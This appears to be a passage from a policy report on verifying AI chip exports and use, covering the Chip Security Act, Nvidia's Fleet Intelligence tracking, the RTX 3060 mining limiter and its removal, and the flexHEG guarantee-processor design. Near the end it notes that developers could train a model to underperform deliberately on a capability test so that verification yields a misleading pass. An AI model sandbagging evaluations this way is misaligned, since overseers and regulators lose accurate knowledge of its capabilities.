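Congress is close to making location checks compulsory through the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the act was heading for the Senate's annual defence bill with two related measures. One was the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip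 Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The other, the MATCH Act, concerns chipmaking machines.

Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had endorsed the measures. Negotiators released the bill's final text, which included all three measures, on 8 December, according to the Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026). The House Rules Committee was due to consider the bill the next day, before final votes in both chambers. As of 9 December, the bill had not become law.

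The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 leaves the technical questions open. Its central clause, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion. This requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable" and with techniques feasible when the act becomes law. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or something physical, and periodic inspections of the buyer's site would qualify. Rehman, who makes no claim to legal expertise, points out that these inspections need not be unannounced, so an owner could move chips before the inspectors came.

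The March text therefore sets no accuracy requirement, no reply time and no rule for chips that do not reply, so a laboratory could not test a product against it. The Commerce Department would have to write something like the table above. Negotiators may have changed the terms since March.

Campaigners and critics disagree about whether the Chip Security Act would make chips less secure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that hackers could exploit the added functions. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour, replies that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches. However, the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A vendor could still add one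 voluntarily, or because a later law required it.

### "Untested" or already built?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) dates the original article to 12 November and notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not answer the magazine's questions.

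Foster wants the bill to pass, and nobody else has confirmed the conversation. But Foster once designed chips as a particle physicist and made a similar claim in 2025, before the bill existed. Independent experts told Reuters at the time that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already in Nvidia's chips (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). Kellerman reports in *This Chip will Self-Destruct* that a start-up has since used replies from Google's data centres to locate an H100 to within 500 kilometres.

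Nvidia's own actions have weakened the industry's case further. On 30 November 2026, it announced that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Stanciuc's *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026) relays Bloomberg's view that the wider compliance plan is a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

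In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Techkoll reports that he has since acknowledged, at a recent hearing in Congress, that some of the company's chips had reached China despite the restrictions.

Tracking is clearly possible when customers cooperate, and Fleet Intelligence appears to be doing it, but nobody seems to have published a test in which skilled attackers who own the chips try to fake a location. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for refusing. The signed reports reportedly work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, not on the H100, even though the H100 supports attestation for other purposes. Nvidia supplies the software, the signing keys and the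 coverage figure, so Fleet Intelligence lacks the independence that CSET recommended.

### China's questions about the H20

A restriction that one government wants on chips can look like a security risk to another. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip with reduced performance that Nvidia had designed for China under US export limits. The regulator cited American proposals for tracking chips and claims by American experts that the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was ready. It published no evidence of a back door.

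Nvidia denied that its chips contained a backdoor. A few days later, its chief security officer wrote that they had "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." and never should, because hackers or hostile states could exploit any such control. The company distinguished such controls from monitoring software that customers choose to install. Its Fleet Intelligence software began as optional monitoring, but it is no longer really optional for a neocloud that must use it to keep buying chips.

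No conformance suite could have settled the dispute, because it would probably never send any secret message that could switch a chip off. Chinese engineers would learn far more by reading the firmware's source code and rebuilding the firmware from it, but Nvidia keeps the source closed. American officials, by contrast, need to know that a tracking function will still work after the chip has left Nvidia's control.

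### A limiter that its maker switched off by mistake

Nvidia has tried to restrict what owners do with its chips, for commercial reasons. In February 2021, during a shortage of graphics cards, it released the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. Nvidia wanted gamers to get the cards and offered miners a separate product. It said that the driver, the chip and the card's firmware authenticated one another to stop anyone removing the limiter.

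About three weeks later, Nvidia published a test version of a driver that included internal development code, which removed the limiter in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it. That May it began selling cards with a revised limiter, and a year later the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed on the limited cards.

Running a mining program on the new driver before release and measuring its speed would have caught the first failure, because the result would have shown that the limiter was gone. Testing every release against a list is therefore worthwhile even for functions that hostile owners will attack, since the vendor can also break them by accident. But once a signed driver without the limiter was public, testing the next driver could not undo the release. Clause 8 of the specification addresses this problem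 by making the chip refuse such versions.

Later attacks on the limiter came from outside Nvidia and took much longer. Miners had only money at stake, and a government trying to evade a limit on training would have far more resources than they did.

### FlexHEG: a second processor that everyone can inspect

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes flexHEG, a design meant to satisfy governments that distrust both the operator and the vendor. Each AI chip, or group of chips, would share a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor". All data and instructions going in or out would pass through this processor, which could also read part of the AI chip's internal state.

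This arrangement would reduce the verifier's dependence on the vendor's driver. A driver might report only half the work it sent to the chip, but the guarantee processor would read the instructions themselves and could sign its own count. Devices could combine their counts into a single statement, for example that training a model took fewer than an agreed number of operations, without revealing the exact number or the model's design. A developer could also release an encrypted model that would run only on approved devices with its safeguards in place.

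The enclosure protects against tampering by the owner. If sensors detected an attempt to open it, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign anything. The enclosure could also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

The design and software would be public so each state could study them. The participants would choose who sets the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of states jointly. Devices might have to install an update every three months or stop working. That would be a kill switch of the kind Nvidia rejects, although sharing control among several states could prevent any one of them from using it alone. Each update would also need review and testing before the deadline, which is demanding for a device meant to withstand governments.

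Publishing a chip's design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and colleagues say that states would have to monitor the supply chain, and inspectors could also take finished devices apart. Random sampling would work better here than for a back door that needs only one chip, because hiding a large training run would mean altering many devices. If a country with a million devices wanted to hide a forbidden run on 50,000 of them, it would have to alter 5% of its devices, and inspectors who dismantled 59 chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered device. This assumes that they would recognise the alteration, which is difficult in circuits with billions of transistors, and that the country had declared all its devices.

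Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and the rules they can support. They also acknowledge that developers could train a model to underperform on a capability test. A device could then correctly prove that the model had failed the test, but the result would be misleading.

### Overlapping checks

Baker and colleagues' objection about untrusted suppliers also applies to flexHEG. AI chip makers have not usually built their products to withstand a determined government, and weak security practice at a supplier could leave a flaw in every device, including those that report on the others. An open design would expose some of these flaws before production, but it would not reveal a stolen signing key or a change made in the factory.

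Baker and colleagues propose verifying international agreements with six largely independent layers of checks. One layer uses security features built into AI chips. Two others use separate devices attached to the equipment, such as recorders on the network cables or sensors that measure power. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

These layers could catch each other's failures. If a meter inside the chips reported that a data centre was idle while a power sensor showed it running at full load, inspectors would know to look further. The verifying state could help design and build the sensor, which wouldn't need the vendor's driver. An employee might report an undeclared building full of chips that neither the meter nor the sensor covered.

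The benefit of layering checks depends on the layers failing independently. If three checks each independently missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. If all three relied on one company's chip and an attacker broke that chip's security, they could all fail together. A location check, a meter and a licence inside the same GPU are therefore closer to one layer than to three. Baker and colleagues caution that some of the technologies they describe don't exist yet or still need testing against serious attack, and that the whole system would need safeguards against abuse.
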